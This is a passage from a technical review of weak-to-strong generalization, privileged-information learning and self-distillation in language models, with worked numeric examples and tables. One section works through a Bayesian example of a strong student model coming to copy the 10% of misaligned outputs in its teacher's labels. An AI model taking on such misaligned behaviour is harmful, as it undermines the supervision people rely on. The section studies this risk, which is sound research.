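| 20 | 0 | more than 40 | more than 40 |

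The student therefore fits the teacher's labels best by copying none of the mistakes. If a student always gives neighbours the same answer, this holds whenever c is at least α/(1 − α), where α is the teacher's error rate. The threshold here is 0.25. Real networks are less consistent, but Lang and colleagues' bounds only require a student to give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours.

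They call this effect pseudolabel correction. A related effect, coverage expansion, concerns examples that the teacher skipped. Suppose the teacher is a simple rule that labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and ignores the rest. If the student is wrong on 5% of the correctly labelled reviews and c is again 0.5, the same counting argument shows that it is wrong on less than 10% of the skipped ones. (The condition ignores very small groups, so it can't rule out a few extra errors.)

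Whether a student can correct its teacher's mistakes depends on how the student represents the text. A student that only counts words can fit the teacher's rule perfectly by giving all the weight to "incredible" and "horrible". It then copies every mistake and can only guess on reviews that contain neither word. Lang and colleagues report that a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of sentences, outperformed the rule on the reviews the rule covered and did reasonably well on the rest.

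*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes the student's ability to correct its teacher to overlap examples, which contain both an easy pattern that the teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can. The student learns the hard pattern from these examples and can then apply it where the easy pattern is missing.

This mechanism can fail when the teacher has a blind spot. In the green-car example, if the student's representation groups photographs by colour, a green car's neighbours are other green cars with the same wrong label, so c is close to zero. If the representation groups cars by shape, a green hatchback's neighbours include red and blue ones, whose correct labels override the mistake. Lang and colleagues proved that one can check for expansion with a finite sample, and they found evidence of it in experiments they describe as limited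 in scope. But checking whether mislabelled examples have correctly labelled neighbours requires some clean labels.

### Learning the strong patterns first

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse three mechanisms, two of which depend on regularization. In one, the student makes up for a teacher that regularized too little. In the earlier taxi example, this correction reduced the error from 9.9 to 7.8 after one round of self-distillation.

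In the other case, the student's regularization suits the task better than the teacher's. A student that ignores suitcases but learns the teacher's distance effect in full has an error of 7.65, while one that ignores distance and learns the suitcase effect has an error of 38.25. The student's regularization therefore has to match the truth, and the teacher's labels don't show whether it does.

Regularization can help a student a great deal. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that as data increases, a student's error can fall at the best possible rate even when its teacher's error doesn't fall at all.

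Early stopping can replace the ridge penalty in the taxi example, where gradient descent learns the distance effect nine times as fast as the suitcase effect. After training time t (the number of steps multiplied by the step size, in suitable units), the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−9t) of the teacher's distance effect and 1 − e^(−t) of its suitcase effect. The error formula from the ridge example then gives:

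| Training time | Distance effect kept | Suitcase effect kept | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 10.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 9.3 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 0.50 | 9.9 |

The teacher's own error is 9.9, so the student soon beats it but gradually loses the advantage and ends up as an exact copy.

Theorists have proved similar results for random feature networks, in which only the last layer trains and a wider network is a stronger one. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so that a 10-fold drop in the teacher's error produces a 100-fold drop in the student's. This is the largest improvement allowed by a bound that Medvedev and colleagues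 proved in 2025. The quadratic result holds for a particularly simple kind of target and relies on an unproven assumption about the features. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies a nonlinear student with a linear teacher. With plentiful data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but training too long undoes some of the benefit. With scarce data, overfitting to the teacher's labels can be harmless or harmful, depending on the setting.

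In the linear model of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a limited number of teacher labels can filter out errors even without early stopping. The student's width can also be the limit. Whichever is scarcer determines how much of the teacher's error the student picks up, and increasing the other only reduces estimation noise. If labels are scarcer, adding too many brings the teacher's errors back. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives conditions, including sufficiently weak regularization, under which a strong student can fit almost any teacher's labels on its training examples.

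### What the teacher never learned

Filtering removes mistakes from the teacher's labels, but it can't add anything that the labels lack. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, make this precise for linear regression with stochastic gradient descent. They bound the student's error by a sum of three parts:

- **Propagated teacher error.** The student copies this in full for the patterns it has learned, but only a small fraction of it for those it has not.
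- **Student optimization error.** This is the student's failure to fit the teacher's labels, and it shrinks with more unlabelled data.
- **Irreducible alignment bias.** This comes mainly from patterns that the student could represent but the teacher could not. More data from the same teacher can't remove it.

Suppose taxis charge 2 per kilometre plus a flat 4 at night, and half of all trips are at night. If the teacher's inputs don't include the time, its best prediction is the distance charge plus 2. A student that has the time as an input, but starts with all its weights at zero, learns to make the same prediction, because the teacher's labels don't depend on the time. Its mean squared error is 4, the same as the teacher's, however many labels it gets.

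Wu and colleagues also prove that a student with enough unlabelled examples beats its teacher. The proof assumes that both models can represent the task fully, so it covers noisy teachers but not teachers with this kind of blind spot.

### Knowledge from pretraining

Pretraining can help a student fill in what its teacher never learned. Suppose the student already has a single feature equal to the true fare, including the night surcharge, and fine-tuning only adjusts the feature's weight and adds a constant. Distances have a standard deviation of 3 kilometres and don't depend on the time of day. The variance of the true fare is then 36 from distance plus 4 from the surcharge, and the best fit to the teacher's labels, which omit the surcharge, gives the feature a weight of 36/(36 + 4) = 0.9.

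This student predicts fares 3.6 higher at night, although no label included the surcharge. Its mean squared error is 0.4, compared with the teacher's 4. A student with separate features for distance and time is flexible enough to copy the teacher's error. Pretraining helps here because it linked the two parts of the fare.

Similarly, in Moniri and Hassani's third mechanism, the student learns easy, task-specific features from its teacher and relies on its broader pretraining for harder features that the teacher can't capture. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also treats weak labels as a way to elicit knowledge the student already has.

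Yao, Wang and colleagues argue in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) that pretraining is essential for large language models. In their theory, the correct answer depends on one direction in a space with d dimensions, through a function with no overall linear or quadratic trend. A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, whose correlation with the correct one is typically around 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. When the number of examples is only proportional to d, this signal is too weak to detect above the noise, and the student learns almost nothing.

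The theory models pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this direction is close enough to the correct one, training on the teacher's labels moves the student closer, until the teacher's systematic errors prevent further improvement. For three example functions, the proof guarantees this only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the function, but in simulations the student improved from up to about 50 degrees away.

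These results don't quite establish that pretraining is what lets a student beat its teacher. The student without pretraining fails even on clean labels, so the task is too hard to learn from scratch with that many examples. The theorem about pretrained students limits their distance from the truth but doesn't compare it with the teacher's. In the simulations, students with good starting points quickly overtook the teacher, then slowly drifted back towards its level of error.

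Yao and colleagues also tested 154 checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. Teachers with about 1 billion parameters labelled which of two chatbot responses was more helpful or more harmless. Early checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, failed to beat their teacher, but later ones did, and their accuracy eventually levelled off.

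The best predictor of the students' performance was how well a linear classifier could detect the relevant concept in a checkpoint's activations. In one case, this explained about 90% of the variation. But the students were also linear classifiers on frozen activations, so a close relationship is unsurprising. Freezing the model also prevented the early checkpoints from learning better features during fine-tuning, which biased the test in favour of pretraining.

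Yao and colleagues accept that students without pretraining can beat their teachers in simpler settings, such as random feature networks. Their claim is about hard tasks and language models, where the checkpoints are reasonable evidence that pretraining matters a lot.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The choice of loss also affects which mistakes a student copies. Ordinary distillation minimizes forward KL, KL(teacher, student), which heavily penalizes the student for giving almost no probability to an answer that has meaningful probability under the teacher. The student therefore tends to cover all of the teacher's answers, including wrong ones. Reverse KL, KL(student, teacher), penalizes the student for favouring answers that are unlikely under the teacher, and lets it concentrate on the teacher's most probable answer.

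Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue that reverse KL works better than forward KL for learning from weak teachers, because the small probabilities these teachers assign are often noise. They also prove a misfit guarantee similar to Mulgund and Pabbaraju's.

If a student can match its teacher exactly, minimizing either forward KL or reverse KL makes it reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The two losses give different results when the student has to compromise, for example by giving three similar cars the same probability. With forward KL, that probability is the average of the teacher's probabilities for the three cars. With reverse KL, the student's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are the average of the teacher's log-odds, which gives confident labels more influence.

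| Teacher's probabilities of "car" for three cars | Student with forward KL | Student with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

In the first row, the teacher is unsure about the car it mislabels, so reverse KL gives that label less influence. In the second row, one very confident mistake outweighs two correct labels. Reverse KL therefore helps if the teacher tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and hurts if the teacher is confident in its mistakes.

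Reverse cross-entropy is reverse KL without the term that rewards the student for staying uncertain. On a single example, it pushes the student all the way to the teacher's top answer, whether the teacher gave that answer a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. *On the Emergence of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) accordingly finds that reverse cross-entropy is much less sensitive to the teacher's confidence than ordinary cross-entropy.

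In experiments with four sizes of GPT-2, Yao and colleagues found that reverse KL produced a better student than forward KL in all 12 combinations of models and datasets. But with larger Qwen2.5 models, the difference was only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points at an accuracy of about 95%, which could easily be chance. The advantage was much clearer when they reversed some of the teacher's labels at random. The table shows the accuracy of a GPT-2-Medium student whose teacher was the smallest GPT-2.

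| Labels reversed | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 92.4% |
| 20% | 86.3% | 91.3% |
| 30% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| 40% | 72.8% | 80.6% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 45.4% |

When half the labels are reversed, they carry no information, so neither loss can be expected to work. Each figure comes from a single run, and the benefit was smaller for a larger student (92.2% against 91.3% with 30% reversed). Random reversals are easier to filter out than a teacher's consistent mistakes. Because every task had only two possible answers, these experiments don't test the argument about noise spread over many unlikely answers.

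### Will a strong enough student predict its teacher's mistakes?

Weak-to-strong generalization may stop working as students become more capable. A November 2025 Alignment Forum post argues that a strong enough student with enough labels should learn to predict its teacher, mistakes included. By contrast, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)* (Geng, Hansen and Li, 2026) presents a result that doesn't require the student to have more capacity than its teacher.

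The post accepts that a moderately strong student may not imitate its teacher. In an example from its comments, 90% of a teacher's outputs are aligned with what people want and 10% are misaligned. A student that can only model the teacher as entirely aligned or entirely misaligned will settle on "aligned" and then behave better than the teacher. A stronger student can also model the teacher as a 90–10 mixture, which predicts the teacher's outputs better.

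A short calculation shows how quickly that student would switch. Suppose its "aligned" hypothesis allows for 1% misaligned outputs, and it initially considers the mixture a million times less likely. If exactly 10% of the teacher's outputs are misaligned, Bayes' rule gives:

| Teacher outputs seen | Odds of "mixture" to "aligned" | Student's own misaligned outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0014 to 1 | 1.0% |
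| 100 | 1.9 to 1 | 6.9% |
| 200 | 3.5 million to 1 | 10.0% |

A strong preference for good behaviour only delays imitation. Starting odds of one in a trillion would just double the number of outputs needed. The post suggests treating the teacher's labels as weak evidence and capping their total influence, however many there are. In this example, capping it at the equivalent of 50 outputs would keep the student at 1.0%.

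The theorem and the objection are compatible because they concern different stages of training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* points out that Geng, Hansen and Li's result relies on stopping before convergence, whereas the objection assumes a student that can represent its teacher's mistakes and trains on enough labels to learn them. In the early-stopping table for taxi fares, the same student beats its teacher partway through training, with an error of 7.3, and ends with the teacher's error of 9.9.

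A simplified version for linear regression, which isn't their proof, shows why some improvement is so hard to avoid. Suppose the teacher's weight on one input is the true weight w plus a random error with variance v and an average of zero. If the student has learned a share s of the teacher's weight, the expected squared errors of the two weights are:

- **Teacher:** v
- **Student:** (1 − s)² × w² + s² × v

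When s is just below 1, the student loses very little signal, because (1 − s)² is tiny, but sheds about 2(1 − s)v of the noise. At s = 0.99 with w = 1 and v = 0.1, its error is 0.0981 instead of 0.1. Any positive amount of noise therefore allows some improvement, though perhaps a very small one. The argument fails if the teacher's weights are consistently too small, since stopping early then shrinks them further.

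A guarantee that a good stopping point exists also doesn't tell a developer where it is, and finding it may take clean labels.

Burns and colleagues found some evidence for each side. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, the opposite of what the objection implies for very strong students, but the improvement nearly vanished when copying took no skill. According to the post, imitation would also become easier if a student's pretraining data contained many of its teacher's outputs, because the student would already have practised predicting them.

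## How does a teacher help by seeing information the student will not have?

A hospital may want to predict from a patient's current symptoms whether a treatment will have worked after a year. Its records of past patients also show how their symptoms developed in the first three months. A model for new patients can't use this information, because it doesn't exist yet, but a teacher can use it during training. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, called this learning using privileged information. The example appears in Gavrilov's *SVM+* (2012), a summary of their work.

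Each training example has three parts:

- **x**, the ordinary description (current symptoms)
- **x\***, the privileged description (symptoms over the next three months)
- **y**, the correct answer (the outcome after a year)

The student has to predict y from x alone. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, argue that privileged information exists for almost any learning problem. In one of their examples, a pathologist's written report on a biopsy image can help train a classifier that receives only the image.

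### SVM+

Vashist and Vapnik's method is a version of the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. An SVM computes a score, w·x + b, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and predicts the class from its sign. If y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, every training example should have y(w·x + b) of at least 1. Real data rarely allow this, so each example i gets a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which it may fall short:

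minimize ½|w|² + C × (sum of all ξᵢ), subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The constant C sets the penalty for slack, but each slack adds an unknown. With 20 symptoms and 1,000 patients, the SVM has to find 20 weights, a constant term and 1,000 slacks, which is more unknowns than patients.

SVM+ calculates the slacks from the privileged description instead, as ξᵢ = w\*·x\*ᵢ + d. If the follow-up consists of three measurements, three weights and a constant replace the 1,000 slacks, and the total falls from 1,021 unknowns to 25. A penalty on w\* also keeps this slack function simple. The slack function uses the privileged description to model how hard each training example is. If patients with an erratic follow-up tend to be hard to predict, they all get a large slack, and the student doesn't distort its rule to fit them. The slack function serves as the teacher in SVM+, although it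 doesn't write labels, and the developer discards it after training.

Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, relate SVM+ to an SVM that weights some training examples more than others. The weighted SVM can reproduce any SVM+ solution, and with a very large validation set, it can learn weights that make it outperform SVM+. Privileged information is thus one way to find good weights, and it is most useful when there is little clean data for finding them.

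### From 1/√n to 1/n

Learning theory limits how much higher a student's error rate can be than that of the best rule it could have learned. With n training examples, this limit shrinks roughly as 1/n if some rule fits all the labels, but only as 1/√n if none does. Vapnik and Izmailov suspected that the slacks cause the difference. In support, they cite a proof that if an oracle told the student the slacks of the best rule, it would learn at the 1/n rate even when no rule fits all the labels.

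With n = 10,000 examples, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001. Ignoring constants, the student's error would be 1 percentage point above the best possible at the slow rate and 0.01 points above it at the fast rate. At the fast rate, the student would need only 100 examples to get within 1 point.

No real teacher knows the slacks, though. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, proved the 1/n rate for a simplified version of SVM+ without an oracle, but under demanding conditions:

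- Some function of the privileged description must match the best student rule's loss on every possible example. In the hospital, the follow-up data would have to reveal exactly how badly the best symptom-based rule does on each patient.
- No combination of student rule and slack function may be nearly as good as the best combination but very different from it. Otherwise the fast rate begins only at a very large n.

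If the first condition fails, the bound still shrinks at the 1/n rate, but towards the slack function's error, which may be higher than the best rule's error.

Pechyony and Vapnik also constructed a problem in which privileged information provably helps. An ordinary student has to choose between two very different rules with error rates of 1/4 − 2ε and 1/4 + ε. If ε is 0.001, these rates are 24.8% and 25.1%, and the fast 1/n bound doesn't apply to the ordinary student until it has about 56,000 examples. With a suitable privileged description, the student can learn at the 1/n rate with far fewer examples.

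Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found a mistake in this theory. Pechyony and Vapnik had assumed that the capacity of the combined problem is the sum of the student's capacity and the slack function's. Capacity here is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of rules can label in every possible way. Sharoni and Sabato give a case where both capacities are 1 but the combined capacity is 3. They also prove that the combined capacity is at most about 14 times the sum plus one, so the 1/n rate still holds, with a worse constant.

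They also show that, with right-or-wrong losses, this method can't guarantee an improvement over ordinary learning in the worst case unless the slack function's capacity is similar to or smaller than the student's. For instance, high-resolution photographs may be too rich a source of privileged information for a classifier of low-resolution ones.

In practice, the gains have been much smaller than one might expect from the rates. Celik, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Detection under Privileged Information*, tried several methods on malware detection, face recognition and similar tasks. The largest relative reduction in error on each task ranged from 7.3% to 16.9%, so an error rate of 10% would fall to between 8.3% and 9.3%. The researchers also warn that careless use of privileged information can lead to poor detection.

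### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, combined privileged information with soft labels. Their method, generalized distillation, has three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict y from the privileged description x\*.
2. Compute the teacher's soft labels for the training examples.
3. Train a student to predict y from x, with a loss that mixes the correct labels and the soft labels.

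If the teacher's input x\* is the same as the student's input x and the teacher is larger than the student, this is ordinary distillation. Lopez-Paz and colleagues point out that if x\* is privileged information, the teacher can be simpler than the student. For example, a classifier of biopsy images has to be flexible because pixels can depict buildings and animals as well as tissue. A pathologist's report uses narrow, specialized language, so a small model may learn to classify reports from a few examples.

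In the hospital example, the student gains labels that vary less than the recorded outcomes. Suppose half of the patients with certain symptoms improve within three months. Of those who improve, 90% recover within the year, compared with 10% of the others. The student should therefore predict a 50% chance of recovery from these symptoms alone. The recorded outcomes are 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25, while the teacher's soft labels are 0.1 or 0.9, with a variance of 0.16, so an average of 100 soft labels is as precise as an average of 156 outcomes.

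This assumes that the teacher's estimates of 90% and 10% are accurate, which is plausible because the teacher can pool patients with all kinds of symptoms. It also assumes that the original symptoms affect recovery only through the three-month result. Otherwise, the soft labels are biased. If the privileged information revealed the outcome, the soft labels would equal the recorded outcomes and the student would gain nothing.

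Lopez-Paz and colleagues also compare learning rates. They assume that, with n training examples, the student alone learns at a rate of (student's capacity)/√n, the teacher at (teacher's capacity)/n, and the student from the teacher at (student's capacity)/n^r, where r is between ½ and 1. If n is 10,000, the student's capacity is 50 and the teacher's is 1, then, ignoring constants, the student's excess error is 0.5 without the teacher. With the teacher, it is the sum of the last two terms, which is 0.5001 if r is ½ and 0.0051 if r is 1. The teacher's own fast learning therefore isn't enough, and the benefit to the student depends almost entirely on r. Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe that r is generally above ½, because a soft label contains more information than a correct label, but they don't prove it.

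### When the information helps

They tested the method on four artificial problems, each with 200 training examples and 50 features. The students trained only on soft labels (α = 1). The last column shows the highest accuracy that any linear rule could reach with the student's features, which was calculated separately and isn't from their paper.

| Privileged information | Teacher | Student alone | Student with teacher | Student's limit |
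|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true boundary, when labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% | about 96% |
| The 3 features that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| The features without noise | 90% | 68% | 70% | 75% |
| The 3 features that matter, different for every example | 96% | 55% | 56% | about 58% |

Privileged information clearly helped in the first two cases, where the student could in principle have worked it out from its own features. The distance from the boundary is a weighted sum of the 50 features, and the three relevant features are among them. But the student didn't know the right weights, and 200 yes-or-no labels leave them very uncertain. A soft label also indicates how far an example is from the boundary, so 51 exact soft labels would be enough to find all 50 weights and the constant.

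In the other two cases, the student can't recover what the teacher sees. In one, the teacher sees the clean features, but these don't help predict the noise that the student will face on a new example, and the gain of 2 points was not statistically significant. In the last problem, the three features that matter are chosen at random for each example, and the student can't infer the choice from its input, so it could not have matched the teacher's 96%.

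The method also worked on real images. A teacher given handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels significantly improved a student given them at 7 × 7, though the benefit shrank as the number of training images grew. On CIFAR-10, where the student's images had added noise, soft labels for only the 300 labelled images didn't help. Soft labels for all 50,000 training images did help, which suggests the teacher was useful there mainly because it could label more data.

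### The imitation gap

A privileged teacher can seriously harm a student that has to choose actions, because the teacher never needs to gather information. Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind one of two doors. The teacher opens the correct door immediately because it knows which one that is. The student doesn't know, but it can look first, which reduces its reward by 0.1. The table compares three students, each of which opens the correct door if it looks. The imitation loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student's first move matches the teacher's.

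| Student's first move | Imitation loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a random door | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Looks half of the time, otherwise opens a random door | 1.39 | 0.7 |
| Always looks | infinite | 0.9 |

Imitation therefore trains the student to guess, which earns 0.5 instead of 0.9. More demonstrations don't help, because the teacher never looks in any of them. Similarly, a language model might not learn to check its work if the teacher's prompt already contains the answer.

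In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's behaviour and what the student learns from it. They prove that a sufficiently flexible student learns the average of the teacher's action probabilities across all situations that look the same to it. In the door example, that average is 50% for each door and 0% for looking.

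In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a line and has to reach a goal at one of the two ends. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the agent can see one step ahead. The best strategy is to walk toward one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. A teacher that knows where the goal is walks straight to it. Its student sees the teacher go left and right equally often, so it learns to wander at random until it can see an end, which takes 91 steps on average.

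In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher could see. Students learned a nearly optimal strategy from teachers that saw exactly as far as they did. Teachers that saw even slightly farther were much worse for their students, although the largest differences weren't always the most harmful. A teacher that sees less can therefore teach better, even though it takes longer to find the goal on its own.

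### Imitating only where it is possible

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, uses imitation in some situations and reinforcement learning in others:

1. Give the student's network a second output, the auxiliary policy, and train it only to imitate the teacher.
2. In each situation, measure the KL divergence between the teacher and the auxiliary policy.
3. Calculate a weight, w = e^(−k × KL), where k is a positive constant.
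4. Train the student on w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reinforcement-learning loss.

Before the student has looked behind the doors, the auxiliary policy can only guess which one is correct, so the KL divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With k = 4, the imitation weight w is 0.06, and the student learns mostly from rewards, which favour looking. After the student has looked, the auxiliary policy can match the teacher exactly, so w is 1 and the student learns to open the correct door by imitation.

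In Poisoned Doors, a harder problem, one door gives a reward of 1 but requires a fixed, unknown code. One of the other doors gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2, and only the teacher knows which door gives 2. With four doors, a student that imitates the teacher chooses at random among the three without a code and gets an average reward of −0.67. The table shows results for this problem and three others. In the lava maze, the teacher gives random advice near the goal. The two navigation tasks use realistic 3D buildings.

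| Training | Poisoned Doors (reward) | Lava maze with faulty teacher (reward) | Navigating to coordinates (success) | Finding an object (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Imitation | −0.59 | 0.02 | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Both, without adaptive weights | −0.17 | 0.74 | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.94 | 88.2% | 29.9% |

ADVISOR did best on the first three tasks. On the fourth, plain reinforcement learning had a slightly higher success rate by the end, but after a tenth of the training ADVISOR's rate was about twice as high (22.7% against 11.1%). Weihs and colleagues tested mainly navigation, where a shortest-path program is a reliable teacher and takes little compute, so it is unclear how well the method works on other kinds of task.

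The result with the faulty teacher probably depends on the bad advice being random, which keeps w low. Consistently wrong advice would be easy to learn, so w would be close to 1 and the student would copy it.

*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is about teachers whose extra information lets them earn more reward than any student could. The researchers give criteria that such a teacher must meet for a student to learn the best strategy available to it from advice alone. The teacher in the door example can't meet them, because it never advises the student to look. For such cases, the researchers propose ELF Distillation, which uses rewards as well as advice. They report that it beat several strong alternatives in simple grid worlds and a 3D video game.

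### Distillation or reinforcement learning?

A developer can also train the student directly by reinforcement learning, without a privileged teacher. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, compared the two approaches on simulated walking robots. The teacher knew the robot's exact state, while the student usually saw only the last three camera images. These images reveal most of what the teacher knows, so the student seldom has to seek out information.

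When the robots moved exactly as commanded, distillation gave the best results on all three tasks and took less time than reinforcement learning, but only when the student acted and the teacher provided the action it would have taken in each situation. Students trained only on recordings of the teacher did well on the easiest task but worse on the two harder ones.

Song and colleagues then added random noise to the robots' movements. As the noise grew, reinforcement learning overtook distillation. Letting the student see more past images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but didn't help distillation.

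Their theory suggests why. Suppose a fraction δ of the observations can mislead the student. If the world is predictable, earlier observations help the student correct for a misleading one, and each extra observation multiplies part of the bound on the student's loss by √(8δ), or 0.28 when δ is 1%. If the situation instead changes completely at random at every step, earlier observations are useless, and a student that misreads 1% of situations departs from its teacher at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. This case is easy for reinforcement learning, because each step is a separate, simple problem.

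Song and colleagues also found that, for robots with a noise level of 0.2, some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at that level, by a large margin on one task and a small one on the other. They attribute this to the teachers' smoother behaviour. Suppose a teacher leans 10 degrees left or right depending on a detail the student can't see. The student learns the average, which is not to lean at all, and is always off by 10 degrees. If the teacher had learned to lean only 2 degrees, the student would be off by 2. The benefit disappeared when the robots moved exactly as commanded, probably because the student could then work out nearly everything the teacher saw.

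## Does a language model teach itself better when it is shown the answer?

A language model can be its own teacher, because it makes better-informed predictions when its prompt contains the solution. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) trains the model to make those predictions without the solution. It often raises scores on competition mathematics, but several studies from 2026 found that the solution contributes little to the gain. Training a model to closely imitate the teacher that sees the solution can even make it reason worse.

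### How OPSD works

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, train a model in four steps:

1. The student reads a problem and writes a response.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the problem, a worked solution and the student's response. It writes nothing itself.
3. At every position in the response, both models give a probability for each possible next token.
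4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If y₁…yₜ₋₁ is what the student has written before position t, the loss is:

loss = average over t of KL(teacher given problem, solution and y₁…yₜ₋₁, student given problem and y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Suppose that after a correct step, the student gives "So" a probability of 0.70 as the next word and "Wait" 0.30. The teacher is given the solution, which agrees with the step, so it gives "So" 0.95 and "Wait" 0.05. The KL divergence is 0.20, and reducing it makes the student less likely to stop and reconsider.

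The student gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole response. But much of this feedback concerns style. In the smallest model that Zhao and colleagues trained, the average divergence was 0.85 on words such as "wait" and "so" and 0.14 on mathematical ones. They therefore clipped the loss, capping how much each possible token could add to it.

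The experiments used Qwen3 models, which can either reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly. During training, the student answered directly and the teacher used thinking mode. The tests also used thinking mode. The table shows average accuracy on three competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, which have 30 problems each.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | Reinforcement learning (best) | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD (best) |
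|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The "best" columns use the best checkpoint for each competition, which inflates the scores. At step 100, OPSD was clearly ahead only for the smallest model, and longer training could make performance collapse. Its main advantage was that it generated far fewer tokens in training, with one response of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while reinforcement learning used eight of up to 16,000.

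### Training the teacher as well

A model may not be able to use privileged information at first. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) therefore trained teacher and student together in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. Their models had to plan trips or handle customer-service requests by calling software tools over many steps. The privileged information came from successful attempts by a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.1. It covered the tools that model had called, but not its reasoning.

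In their method, π-Distill, one set of weights serves as both teacher and student, and only the teacher's prompt contains the privileged information. The teacher attempts the task, and training maximizes a weighted sum of two objectives:

- **Teacher:** reward − β × KL(teacher, student)
- **Student:** reward-weighted imitation of the teacher's attempts − β × KL(teacher, student)

The penalty, of strength β, keeps the teacher close to what the student might do, which should narrow the imitation gap. Penaloza and colleagues also tested a version of OPSD in which the student attempts the task and receives a reward minus β × KL(student, teacher). The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three training runs.

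| Training | Trip planning | Retail service | Airline service (no training tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's attempts and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| OPSD with reward | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| π-Distill, student objective only | 40.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% |
| π-Distill, both objectives | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
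| π-Distill, teacher objective only | 44.1% | 29.7% | 9.3% |

Methods that use privileged information beat plain reinforcement learning by 3 to 17 points on the two kinds of task with training data. The airline results are too noisy to rank the methods. Training only the teacher also improved the student, because the two share weights.

π-Distill generally worked better when the privileged information changed the model's behaviour less. For OPSD, more detailed information usually helped more, but on retail service the most detailed version was the worst for Qwen3-8B. OPSD also improved that model on unfamiliar search tasks while making Qwen3-4B worse.

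### How much does the solution add?

Distillation might help even without the solution, so comparing OPSD with the untrained model doesn't show whether the solution helped. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested this with 5,319 mathematics problems. For each problem, they prepared six versions of the privileged information, all with the same correct answer, and added a control in which the teacher saw only the problem. As in the original method, a teacher in thinking mode scored direct answers, and the tests used thinking mode.

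The table shows how much Qwen3-1.7B improved on 384 test problems after 100 training steps, from an accuracy of about 80%.

| What the teacher sees besides the problem | Average length in tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
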